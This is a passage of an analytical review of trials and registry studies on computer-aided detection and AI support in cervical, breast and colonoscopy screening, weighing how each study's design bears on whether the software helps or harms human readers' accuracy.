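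The readings without CAD were also few and unevenly spread. Half of the 107 radiologists used CAD for 93 percent or more of their mammograms. The 107 together read 337,572 mammograms with CAD and 45,990 without it. If cancer was as common among those 45,990 as among all the study's readings without CAD, they included about 226 cancers, roughly two per radiologist. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of these, compared with 38 at their miss rate with CAD. The entire finding therefore rests on a difference of about 14 missed cancers. Data from a radiologist who caught every cancer, or whose cancers all came up in readings with CAD or all in readings without it, also add nothing to the estimate, so the odds ratio probably reflects the work of far fewer than 107 people.

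Even when radiologists are compared with themselves, their patients may differ, because some of these radiologists worked at one clinic with CAD and another without. One difference that can matter is the time since a woman's last mammogram. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists caught 77 percent of cancers in women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88 percent in women who had gone 28 months or more, probably because the cancers had had longer to grow. In Lehman's full sample, 37 percent of the mammograms without CAD came from women whose last one was two or more years before, compared with about 24 percent of those with CAD. This difference alone would make the readings without CAD look better.

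Lehman's group adjusted for this gap, and for age and ethnicity. The model for the 107 radiologists did not include breast density, which was missing for 40 percent of all the study's mammograms read without CAD. Dense tissue can hide a tumour, so a difference in density between mammograms read with and without CAD could also affect sensitivity. The researchers also suggested that radiologists might have used CAD for the more difficult mammograms. That would lower sensitivity with CAD even if the software did no harm, but it is a less plausible explanation for radiologists who used CAD on nearly every mammogram.

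Lehman's group thought the loss might be real, because other research had found that readers are more likely to overlook a visible cancer when CAD leaves it unmarked. If so, the software did some harm that would not have shown up in the study design its defenders preferred. But the result rests on so few cancers that the registry data support only a reasonable suspicion of harm. For a firmer answer, researchers would have to randomly assign which images readers see with the software and which without.

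## Randomised trials of the older systems in cervical and breast screening

Two British trials used random assignment, and in both, readers examined most of the material twice, once with a machine's help and once without. MAVARIC, a trial of machines for reading cervical smears, provides the clearest randomised evidence that assistance can lower sensitivity. CADET II, a trial of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography, showed no such loss, but it compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it.

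### How machine-assisted smear reading works

In cervical screening, a nurse or doctor takes a sample of cells from the cervix and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide. A reader called a cytoscreener searches the whole slide for abnormal cells under a microscope, moving the slide so that each view overlaps the last. In the MAVARIC trial, this took a little over five minutes per slide, and about nine in ten slides were negative.

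Two machines on the market at the time shortened the search by scanning the slide and selecting the fields of view (the areas visible through the microscope at one time) most likely to contain abnormal cells. Hologic's ThinPrep Imaging System selected 22 fields and Becton Dickinson's FocalPoint system selected 10. The cytoscreener looked at those fields and examined the whole slide only if something in them looked suspicious. Otherwise, the cytoscreener reported the slide as negative.

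CAD in mammography adds marks to an image that the reader can see in full, but a cytoscreener using one of these machines may never see the part of the slide with the abnormal cells. As a safeguard, a second person in English laboratories spent about 90 seconds looking over the whole of every negative slide. MAVARIC kept this check for both manual and machine-assisted reading.

### Two readings of the same slide

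*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports on 73,266 samples collected from women in Greater Manchester between 2006 and 2009. The researchers randomly assigned 24,688 to manual reading only and 48,578 to both manual and machine-assisted reading. After exclusions, 24,566 and 48,271 remained.

The machine-assisted reading came first. Cytoscreeners left no ink on the slide, and a coordinator removed the result sheet before returning the slide to the routine work, so that manual readers would not know whether it had already been read. Including slides that were read only manually also helped, because if the laboratory had read every slide twice, the manual readers would have known that a colleague had already looked. One machine needed a darker stain, so the laboratory used that stain on every slide of that type.

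The worse of the two results determined each woman's care. Women with clearly abnormal cells went for colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if needed. Women with slight changes normally went only if they also tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes virtually all cervical cancer. Kitchener's group mainly counted high-grade lesions, meaning precancer of grade 2 or worse and a few cancers. English doctors treat precancer from grade 2 upwards.

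Both readings used the same slide, so differences between women or in how a nurse took the sample cannot explain a difference in the results. Biopsies showed which of two conflicting readings was right.

| High-grade lesions | Found with the machine | Missed with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Found manually | 577 | 83 |
| Missed manually | 31 | 16 |

Machine-assisted reading found 608 of these lesions and manual reading found 660, a relative sensitivity of 0.92 (95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). Of the 114 lesions that only one method found, manual reading found 83 and machine-assisted reading found 31. If the methods were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials. For lesions of grade 3 or worse, the relative sensitivity was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99).

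The 16 lesions that both methods missed were found only because the women had colposcopy for other reasons. Most women with two negative readings did not have colposcopy, so nobody knows how many lesions both methods missed in total, or the true sensitivity of either. Kitchener's group took a sensitivity of 79 percent for manual reading from an earlier review. On that assumption, using the machines lowered sensitivity by 6.3 percentage points, which exceeded the 5-point limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the methods equivalent.

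### Were the cytoscreeners only being stricter?

Specificity was slightly higher with the machines, at 97.3 percent compared with 96.8 percent for manual reading. With the machines, 260 fewer women without a high-grade lesion received a positive result, but 52 more high-grade lesions were missed, one for every five false positives avoided. Kitchener and colleagues considered this a poor trade-off. They estimated that about 19 percent of the additional colposcopies after manual reading would find a high-grade lesion, a yield the screening programme already accepted as worthwhile.

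A higher threshold would produce the same pattern but explains only part of the loss. Using the 79 percent figure, discrimination (d′) was about 2.65 for manual reading and 2.54 with the machines. If the cytoscreeners had only raised their threshold, by enough to add that half a point of specificity, sensitivity should have fallen by about 2.5 points instead of 6.3. This calculation again assumes equal variance. For any manual sensitivity of 70 percent or more, discrimination comes out lower with the machines even at the top of the confidence interval.

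Even with pairing, differences between readers could have biased the comparison, because Kitchener's group randomly assigned slides but not the staff who read them. A small team trained on the machines did the assisted readings, while a larger pool of staff, including some of that team, did the manual ones. If the small team was less accurate than the pool, its extra misses would look like an effect of the machines. Blinding also differed between the two methods. Manual readers could not tell whether a colleague had already read a slide, but those using the machines could work out that a full manual reading would follow and that a miss would probably not harm the woman, which might have made them less careful.

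### The machine's choice or the person's judgement

To find out why assisted reading missed lesions that manual reading found, two pathologists and the laboratory coordinator reviewed the fields the machines had shown. They could review 61 of the 83 cases. In 46, the machine had shown the abnormal cells, but the cytoscreener had overlooked or misinterpreted them. In the other 15, the reviewers agreed that there was nothing abnormal to see. Six of those 15 were slides the FocalPoint machine had marked as needing no review, so a cytoscreener had looked at a set of fields that left out the abnormality in only nine cases.

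By this count, three-quarters of the misses were human errors. If the 61 cases are typical, machine selection accounts for about 20 of the 83 misses. If the machines had always shown the abnormal cells and cytoscreeners had recognised all 20 of those lesions, relative sensitivity would have risen only from 0.92 to about 0.95.

The count probably overstates how well the machines performed, because every slide in the review came from a woman with a high-grade lesion, including ten control slides that both methods had read correctly. Reviewers of such a set have far more reason to call a doubtful cell abnormal than a cytoscreener whose slides are mostly negative.

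Selecting fields can also make slides harder to judge. The reviewers re-examined 39 of the misread slides to find the cause of the errors. In seven, the abnormal cells lay at the edge of a field, where a person searching manually would have seen them again in the next overlapping view. Nine slides had few cells in the fields, and six had dark, crowded clumps that are hard to interpret. The reviewers thought such slides were harder to judge without seeing the rest of the slide. They found no reason for the errors on another nine slides.

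The quick second look at each whole slide recovered 232 abnormal slides after a negative machine-assisted reading, compared with 176 after a negative manual one, but the gap in sensitivity remained.

### Faster work that the staff disliked

After nearly three years of practice, cytoscreeners took about 1.3 minutes for the first reading of a slide with the ThinPrep machine and 1.6 with FocalPoint. Over a working day that also included other duties, the machines raised the number of slides each person could read by 60 to 80 percent. A laboratory handling 80,000 slides a year would need six full-time cytoscreeners instead of eight or nine.

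Kitchener's group surveyed the five cytoscreeners who were using the machines. Four preferred manual reading and the fifth had no preference. All five strongly agreed that working with the machines was more monotonous, and four found it easier to concentrate when reading manually. The researchers suggested that monotony could have lowered vigilance, which is plausible, but a survey of five people is not enough to establish that monotony caused the misses.

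Inexperience is a less likely cause, because the two methods disagreed at a steady rate throughout the trial. But the protocol did not allow the cytoscreeners to review mismatches with manual reading as they arose, which one of them suggested doing. Without that feedback, three years of practice may not have taught them which cells they were missing.

### Two machines, and slides that nobody needs to read

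The loss of sensitivity was similar with both machines. Among routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, relative sensitivity was 0.90 (0.85 to 0.96) with FocalPoint and 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) with ThinPrep. The trial was too small to show whether one machine was worse than the other, but a fault in one company's software would not explain a loss with both.

FocalPoint did better at a task that involved no human judgement. It ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells and labels up to a quarter of them "no further review", so the laboratory could file them unread. In MAVARIC it gave 22 percent of slides this label. Those slides contained 10 (3.1 percent) of the 321 high-grade lesions among the slides with ranking data, while a random selection of the same size would have contained about 22 percent. Among routine samples, they contained 2 of 222 high-grade lesions. These figures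 leave out any lesion that the manual reader also missed, so they somewhat overstate FocalPoint's performance.

Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing machine-assisted reading but thought the "no further review" label deserved more study. The labour savings did not persuade them because the equipment also cost money, and the cost per high-grade lesion found was almost the same, at £2,892 with the machines and £2,838 without. Their model of 10,000 women's lifetimes predicted 72 cancers with assisted reading and 69 with manual reading. Assisted reading did better when the model also counted the burden of false alarms and unnecessary treatment, but the researchers distrusted that result because its quality-of-life values came from other studies.

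### Studies that favoured the machines

Most earlier studies had found more abnormalities with machines, but many had changed two things at once. Davey and colleagues (2007), for example, divided samples from 55,164 women between an old-style smear and a newer liquid-based slide. Staff read the smears manually and the liquid-based slides with the ThinPrep machine. According to the summary in *MAVARIC*, they found 1.29 more cases of confirmed high-grade disease per 1,000 women with the machine-read slides. That gain could have come from either the machine or the cleaner slide.

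Roberts and colleagues (2007) separated the effect of the machine from that of the liquid-based slides by having staff read the liquid-based slides manually as well. There were 28 false negatives with old-style smears, 14 with liquid-based slides read with the machine, and 9 with liquid-based slides read manually. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the liquid-based slides reduced false negatives and that using the machine offset some of that reduction.

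A Scottish evaluation is harder to reconcile with MAVARIC. Six laboratories randomly allocated about 110,000 samples to manual or ThinPrep-assisted reading. Staff reported high-grade changes in 1.38 percent of the manual group and 1.45 percent of the assisted group, and slight changes in 7.5 and 7.87 percent. The Scottish researchers concluded that the machine was safe. They counted abnormal reports without checking for disease, so the assisted group could have had more false alarms and fewer true lesions even though the totals were similar. Even so, staff in Scotland did not report slight changes less often with the machines, as staff in Manchester had. MAVARIC took place in one laboratory, and the loss may not be the same size in others.

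The question later became much less important in England, where the programme made an HPV test the first step and completed the change in 2019. Cytoscreeners there now examine slides only from women who test positive for the virus. Kitchener's group anticipated this change in 2011, because the HPV test was more sensitive than reading slides and could allow longer gaps between screenings. They also expected abnormalities to be at least as common as before among the slides still read, despite vaccination, so MAVARIC's figures may not apply to those slides.

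### One reader with CAD against two without

CADET II, led by Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen, took place in a breast screening programme that already used two readers. European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). A second reader is expensive and often hard to find. Gilbert's group wanted to know whether software could replace the second reader.

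*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. The main comparison was between the two methods in the 28,723 women whose mammograms were read both ways. The other two groups were far too small to compare, with 12 and 8 cancers according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008). The readers used version 8.1 of ImageChecker, a newer release than the one in Fenton's first study.

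| | Two readers without CAD | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 227 | 199 | 198 |
| Sensitivity | 87.7% | 87.2% |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The sensitivities are too high for both methods, because the researchers did not yet have complete data on interval cancers. This overestimate does not favour either method. A woman had further tests if either reading led to recall, so both methods had missed any cancer that was found later.

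The two methods found almost the same number of cancers but differed on many of them. Assuming at least one method found each of the 227 cancers, both found 170, double reading alone found 29 and the single reader with CAD alone found 28. With 57 cancers found by only one method, chance could easily shift the difference between the totals by 15 in either direction. The trial is therefore compatible with CAD being up to about 7 percentage points worse than a second reader, or 6 points better.

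The half-point difference in recalls amounts to about 140 more women recalled, and chance does not explain it. CAD may not be the only cause. According to NEJM Clinician, when the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a pair of readers made the decision. Such arbitration can remove false alarms, and Gilbert told AuntMinnie that clinics using CAD should also use it to keep recalls low.

### Why matching two readers does not show that CAD helps one

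The CADET II researchers concluded that CAD could improve detection where a single reader is the norm, as in the United States. The trial had no group in which one reader worked without CAD, so this conclusion needs evidence from outside the trial. AuntMinnie cites earlier evidence that a second reader raises detection by 4 to 14 percent. If this held in CADET II, where two readers found 199 cancers and one reader with CAD found 198, one reader alone would have found between 175 and 191, and CAD would have added between 7 and 23.

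But the estimate comes from other programmes and readers. If the second reader added little at these three centres, CAD could have matched double reading while adding little itself. The trial also does not show how many women a single unaided reader would have recalled. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether CAD improved readers' discrimination or just lowered their threshold for recall.

Two smaller studies made the missing comparison, between readers with and without the computer's marks, though neither is a good substitute for a trial. AuntMinnie's *CAD falls short of double reading for breast cancer detection* describes a British study in which readers recorded an opinion, looked at the marks and then revised it. Their sensitivity rose from 90.2 to 91.5 percent, which is about one more cancer detected among the 62 in the study. As in the American studies, this design would not have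 revealed whether readers took a less careful first look than they would have without the software.

The other study used a test set of 120 earlier mammograms that readers had cleared, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports that 19 radiologists identified 32.2 percent of these cancers without CAD and 42.1 percent with it. They also recalled 16.9 percent of the women without cancer when reading without CAD and 23.9 percent with it. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well readers distinguish women with cancer from those without, of 0.50 without CAD and 0.51 with it. The radiologists could therefore have found nearly all the extra cancers without CAD by recalling more women.

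Both trials removed the main doubt about the registries, more by having each woman's test read both with and without the machine than by random allocation. Breast density and the time since the last mammogram, for example, were the same for both readings. In MAVARIC, random allocation mainly served to hide from manual readers which slides a colleague had already seen. This concealment appears to have worked, since they reported abnormalities in 5.5 percent of adequate routine samples whether or not there had been an earlier machine-assisted reading.

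Neither trial tested the suspicion that CAD can make readers miss cancers, which arose because the 107 American radiologists caught fewer cancers when they used it. In MAVARIC, cytoscreeners missed more partly because a machine restricted what they saw, whereas readers using CAD still see the whole mammogram. CADET II used CAD, but its results cannot show whether CAD helped each reader a little or made readers overlook some cancers while helping them find others.

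## Trials and programme data on newer AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

The British trials tested software from the 2000s. Developers have since trained much larger neural networks on far more mammograms, and some of the new systems are more accurate than a radiologist working alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports results for Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. Over 39 months of follow-up, the system had a sensitivity of 54.1 percent and a specificity of 94.3 percent, compared with 43.7 and 95.2 percent for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both sensitivities look low because such a long follow-up counts many cancers that had barely started to grow at screening. Those rates give a d′, the measure of discrimination used above, of 1.68 for the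 software and 1.51 for the radiologist.

The researchers also ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had to reset its threshold because the new cases differed from the old ones, so these accuracy figures may not hold at a new clinic.

### How a programme can improve when its readers do not

Software this accurate can improve a screening programme even if readers judge images no better than before. In the invented programme of 10,000 women, 50 have cancer, and the reader finds 40 of them while raising 960 false alarms. Suppose the software gives high scores to 1,000 women, including 40 of the 50 with cancer. The reader then applies the lower threshold from the earlier table to women with high scores (88 percent sensitivity, 85.4 percent specificity) and the higher threshold to everyone else (68 percent sensitivity, 95.3 percent specificity).

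| | Women | Cancers | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 1,000 | 40 | 35 | 140 |
| Low score | 9,000 | 10 | 7 | 420 |
| Total with software | 10,000 | 50 | 42 | 560 |
| Same reader without software | 10,000 | 50 | 40 | 960 |

The programme finds two more cancers and raises 400 fewer false alarms, although the reader is no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. All of the improvement comes from using the score to decide how strict to be. But among the women with low scores, the reader finds 7 of the 10 cancers and would have found 8 without the software. A trial that reported only the totals would miss this loss. (The example is also generous, because it assumes that the cancers the software scores low are no harder for the reader to see than the others.)

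To find out whether AI harms readers' judgement, researchers have to look separately at the cases the software gets wrong, but few of the studies below did so.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to either ordinary double reading or reading with Transpara, a system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

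The Transpara software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest, so about 92 percent of the women in the AI group had a single reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on, and radiologists were told to do this only at the end of the reading. The software added an extra flag to the highest 1 percent of scores, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9 percent of these women.

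Hiding the marks resembles the rule FDA set for ImageChecker in 1998, but showing the score first deliberately departs from that rule. Hernström's group wanted to create "a beneficial bias", in which radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low scores would raise fewer false alarms there, and those who know that it is more common among high scores would miss fewer cancers. This strategy, also used in the invented example, amounts to using anchoring on purpose.

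Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added two years of follow-up. The main results of the trial are:

| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
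| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Positive predictive value | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

This result is much better than any from the older software. The radiologists found 29 percent more cancers (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent) with seven more false alarms and 44 percent fewer readings. A lower threshold can't explain that, because it would have reduced specificity. These figures give a d′ of 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without, so the AI group's combination of software, rules and radiologists distinguished women with cancer from women without it better than two radiologists did.

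### Did the extra cancers matter?

The researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome because finding more cancer at screening is useful only if it prevents something worse later. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers out of 175. The confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and they could.

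The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the control group; 38 were large, compared with 48; and 43 were of an aggressive subtype, compared with 59. All three differences favour the AI group, which is encouraging, but they aren't independent evidence because the categories overlap within the same small group of women.

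Sensitivity rose significantly, by 6.7 points. About two-thirds of that gain came from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4 percent.

In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers about equal in the two groups. Some of the gap may be chance, but most of it is probably cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed after two years. Levman complained that the American registry studies left out such cancers. Some will be found at the next screening, when they may be harder to treat, and others would never have caused harm.

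Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening with AI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, or still confined to where they began. Screening with AI found 58 more invasive cancers of up to 20 millimetres and four fewer larger ones. Earlier detection should produce this pattern, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the grade whose cells look least abnormal and which tends to grow slowest. AI did not increase the number of in situ cancers of the lowest grade, which are the most likely to be harmless. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers plan to follow the women into the next screening round. If the additional cancers were mostly early versions of dangerous ones, the AI group should then have fewer advanced cancers.

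### What MASAI leaves open about readers

In MASAI, the software selected which women got a second reader, showed a score, provided marks on suspicious areas and added an extra flag to the highest scores. Any of these could have raised detection without making radiologists better at recognising cancer. Like CADET II, MASAI had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it cannot show how much the software helped a single reader.

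A net harm to readers would have shown up, if it was large enough. Had low scores led radiologists to overlook many cancers, the interval cancers would have risen, and the upper end of the confidence interval leaves room for only about 17 more than the control group's 93. A smaller harm could hide behind the gains. If radiologists missed 10 cancers because of a low score but found 86 others because of high scores and marks, the result would still be 76 more cancers. (The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, so any lasting change in their skill would also have affected both.)

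Invasive lobular cancers went against the trend, with screening finding 31 with AI and 40 without. These cancers are often faint on a mammogram, so it makes sense to check whether AI falsely reassured readers about them. But chance could explain the difference, and Hernström's group cite a study that found no tendency for the software to score lobular cancers low.

Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms. They can then compare women with low scores in both groups, and do the same for high scores. This is the right analysis for finding hidden harm, and random assignment makes it much more trustworthy than the registry comparisons. It still won't completely isolate the score's effect on the reader's judgement, because women with low scores had one radiologist who knew the score in the AI group, but two who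 didn't know it in the control group. If fewer cancers were found among low-scoring women in the AI group, the cause could be reassurance from the score or the loss of the second reader.

The radiologists may also have improved with practice. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives the counts from an early analysis of the first 80,033 women as 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 and 59 among the later women, a much wider gap in relative terms. Hernström's group suggested that the radiologists had grown used to the system and perhaps come to trust it more. That is possible, but the later numbers are small enough for chance to explain the change. Growing trust would also make radiologists more likely to follow the software when it is wrong.

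### Germany's PRAIM study

PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose for each one whether to use viewing software with AI from the Berlin company Vara. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

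The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms, which covered 57 percent of all women, as "normal" in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5 percent. An alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged one of these mammograms unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert.

Letting radiologists choose caused a serious problem. Some read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult cases. That moved cancers into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data, giving most weight to mammograms that could about equally well have ended up in either group, considering who read them and whether the software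 had tagged them as normal. The adjustment changed the results a great deal:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value, unadjusted | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Positive predictive value, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

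Before adjustment, radiologists using AI recalled more women, and fewer of those women had cancer. Adjustment reversed both differences. The adjustment is well reasoned, and the 17.6 percent rise in detection held up under several alternative methods. When the researchers tested their model with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference was 0.8 percent, close to the expected zero. But the confidence interval for that test ran from −9.9 to 11.6 percent, so bias could still account for a good part of the gain.

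The safety net provides more direct evidence, because the software recorded the radiologist's assessment before the alert. It showed alerts for 2,233 women. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of those recalls found cancer, compared with about one in seven recalls in the AI group overall. Each woman also had a second radiologist, who might have caught some of these cancers, so Eisemann and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Still, 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0.

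As in the older studies in which radiologists revised an opinion after seeing the marks, radiologists may have looked less carefully the first time because an alert could follow. If so, the same radiologist might have found some of the 204 cancers without the software.

### Cancers among the mammograms tagged as normal

PRAIM also allows a rough check for false reassurance. The software scored every mammogram, including those in the control group, where no radiologist saw the result. So the mammograms it classified as normal can be compared with and without the tag shown to radiologists.

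| Mammograms the software considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these women, compared with the 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. Such a shortfall would be expected if the tag made radiologists overlook cancer. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 6 percent of the time.

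The recalls don't fit that explanation well, though. Reassured radiologists should also have recalled fewer of these women. Eisemann and colleagues expected the tag to "exploit automation bias" in this way, by discouraging needless recalls, but in the unadjusted counts the radiologists recalled slightly more women with AI. Because they chose which mammograms to read with AI, the women in the two groups may have differed. The radiologists read the tagged mammograms quickly, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those without a tag or alert, but nobody timed the control group, and clear mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway.

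Even if the whole shortfall was real, it would amount to 16 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after a safety-net alert. The programme would still detect many more cancers overall, but a small group of women would be worse off. The shortfall also covers only detected cancers. PRAIM has no data yet on interval cancers, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot be properly calculated. Those data should show how many tagged women had a cancer that both radiologists missed.

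As with the older software, more of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ (about 0.6 per 1,000 women) than invasive (about 0.4 per 1,000), and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. MASAI had a better balance, with 70 percent of its additional cancers invasive.

### Studies that kept the software away from the reader

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the software acted as a separate reader. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see its results while reading, so it could not influence their first judgement. The software then sent additional women's cases to a meeting where radiologists saw the AI's findings and made the final decision. Across 55,581 women, one radiologist plus the software found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer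 recalls.

In this trial, the system clearly improved while the readers stayed the same. Detection rose by 4 percent, compared with 29 percent in MASAI. Hernström's group thought MASAI might have done better partly because its radiologists could see the scores and marks while reading. If so, seeing them helped the readers on balance. But the two trials used different software and different recall rules, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

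In ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial published in November 2026, researchers used software to pick out 1,315 women who seemed to be at high risk despite a clear mammogram, and compared those who had an additional MRI scan with those who did not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, 4.8 per 1,000 women in the MRI group had an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes, compared with 26.1 per 1,000 without MRI. This large benefit came from the extra scan, and the trial was not designed to test whether AI helps anyone read a mammogram.

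A Spanish study comes closer to testing AI's effect on readers, because two radiologists read each mammogram whether or not AI was used. According to a summary by Hernström's group, detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, and recalls rose from 6.2 to 6.6 percent. The comparison group came from earlier years, so other changes at the clinics could have contributed to these increases.

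The same caution applies to Denmark, where *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. That drop is too large to dismiss easily, and it contrasts with Fenton's first seven clinics, where false alarms rose.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screenings and found essentially no difference between reading with AI and ordinary double reading, either in cancers found (a ratio of 1.01) or in recalls (1.00). Some of those studies simulated AI on old mammograms, which tends to underestimate the benefit of AI, because when the software flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, no one did the tests that might have proved it right. Many of the programmes also used AI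 to save work, and for that purpose finding as many cancers with fewer readings is a success. Still, the pooled result suggests that MASAI's 29 percent is at the high end of what a new programme should expect.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to the United States. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, point out that American clinics usually have a single reader, screen women every year and use mammography that produces a stack of thin slices. The American registry studies compared how well a single radiologist reads with and without software, which neither MASAI nor PRAIM did. MASAI's radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced, and they recalled about 2 percent of women, compared with around 10 percent for American radiologists.

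England launched an even larger trial on 23 November 2026. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Live boxes in colonoscopy

When the software draws a box around a spot on the live colonoscopy video, the doctor can move closer, view the spot from another angle and decide whether to remove it. A laboratory then checks whether any removed tissue was an adenoma.

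Colonoscopy software has some advantages over software that marks mammograms. A box around a harmless fold usually takes the doctor a few seconds to dismiss, whereas acting on a false mark on a mammogram means calling a healthy woman back. The doctor also learns from the laboratory whether a removed growth was an adenoma. But the software can only mark what the camera shows, so it cannot help with a growth hidden behind a fold if the doctor never looks there. The benefit should therefore depend on how carefully the doctor moves the camera, which may be one reason results vary between hospitals.

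The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) names breast screening and colonoscopy as the two fields where randomised trials provide the strongest evidence that AI helps. A large study from the US Veterans Health Administration has since tested whether the benefit survives in ordinary practice. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Forty-two randomly selected facilities had received GI Genius, an AI system sold by Medtronic, and 97 others served as controls.

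| Colonoscopies with at least one adenoma found | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with the device | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 control facilities | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The adenoma detection rate rose by 4.2 percentage points at facilities where doctors had the device and fell by 0.7 points at facilities without it, a difference of about 5 points. This corresponds to a 22 percent increase in the odds of detection (confidence interval 15 to 28 percent). The design is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison, because anything that changed across the whole health system would have affected the control facilities too. The study measured the effect of having the device available, so the effect of using it would be larger if doctors sometimes left it off.

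The benefit did not depend on the doctor's specialty or years since qualifying. Among doctors who had found adenomas in fewer than 40 percent of colonoscopies, 55 percent exceeded that rate after their facilities introduced the device. But so did 20 percent of such doctors at the control facilities, presumably because some of them had been unlucky in the earlier period. The difference attributable to the device is therefore about 35 percentage points.

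In a survey of doctors who had the device, 40 percent noticed no effect on their detection rate, 46 percent a slight improvement and 2.4 percent a marked one. Half said it produced too many false positives.

### Were the additional growths important ones?

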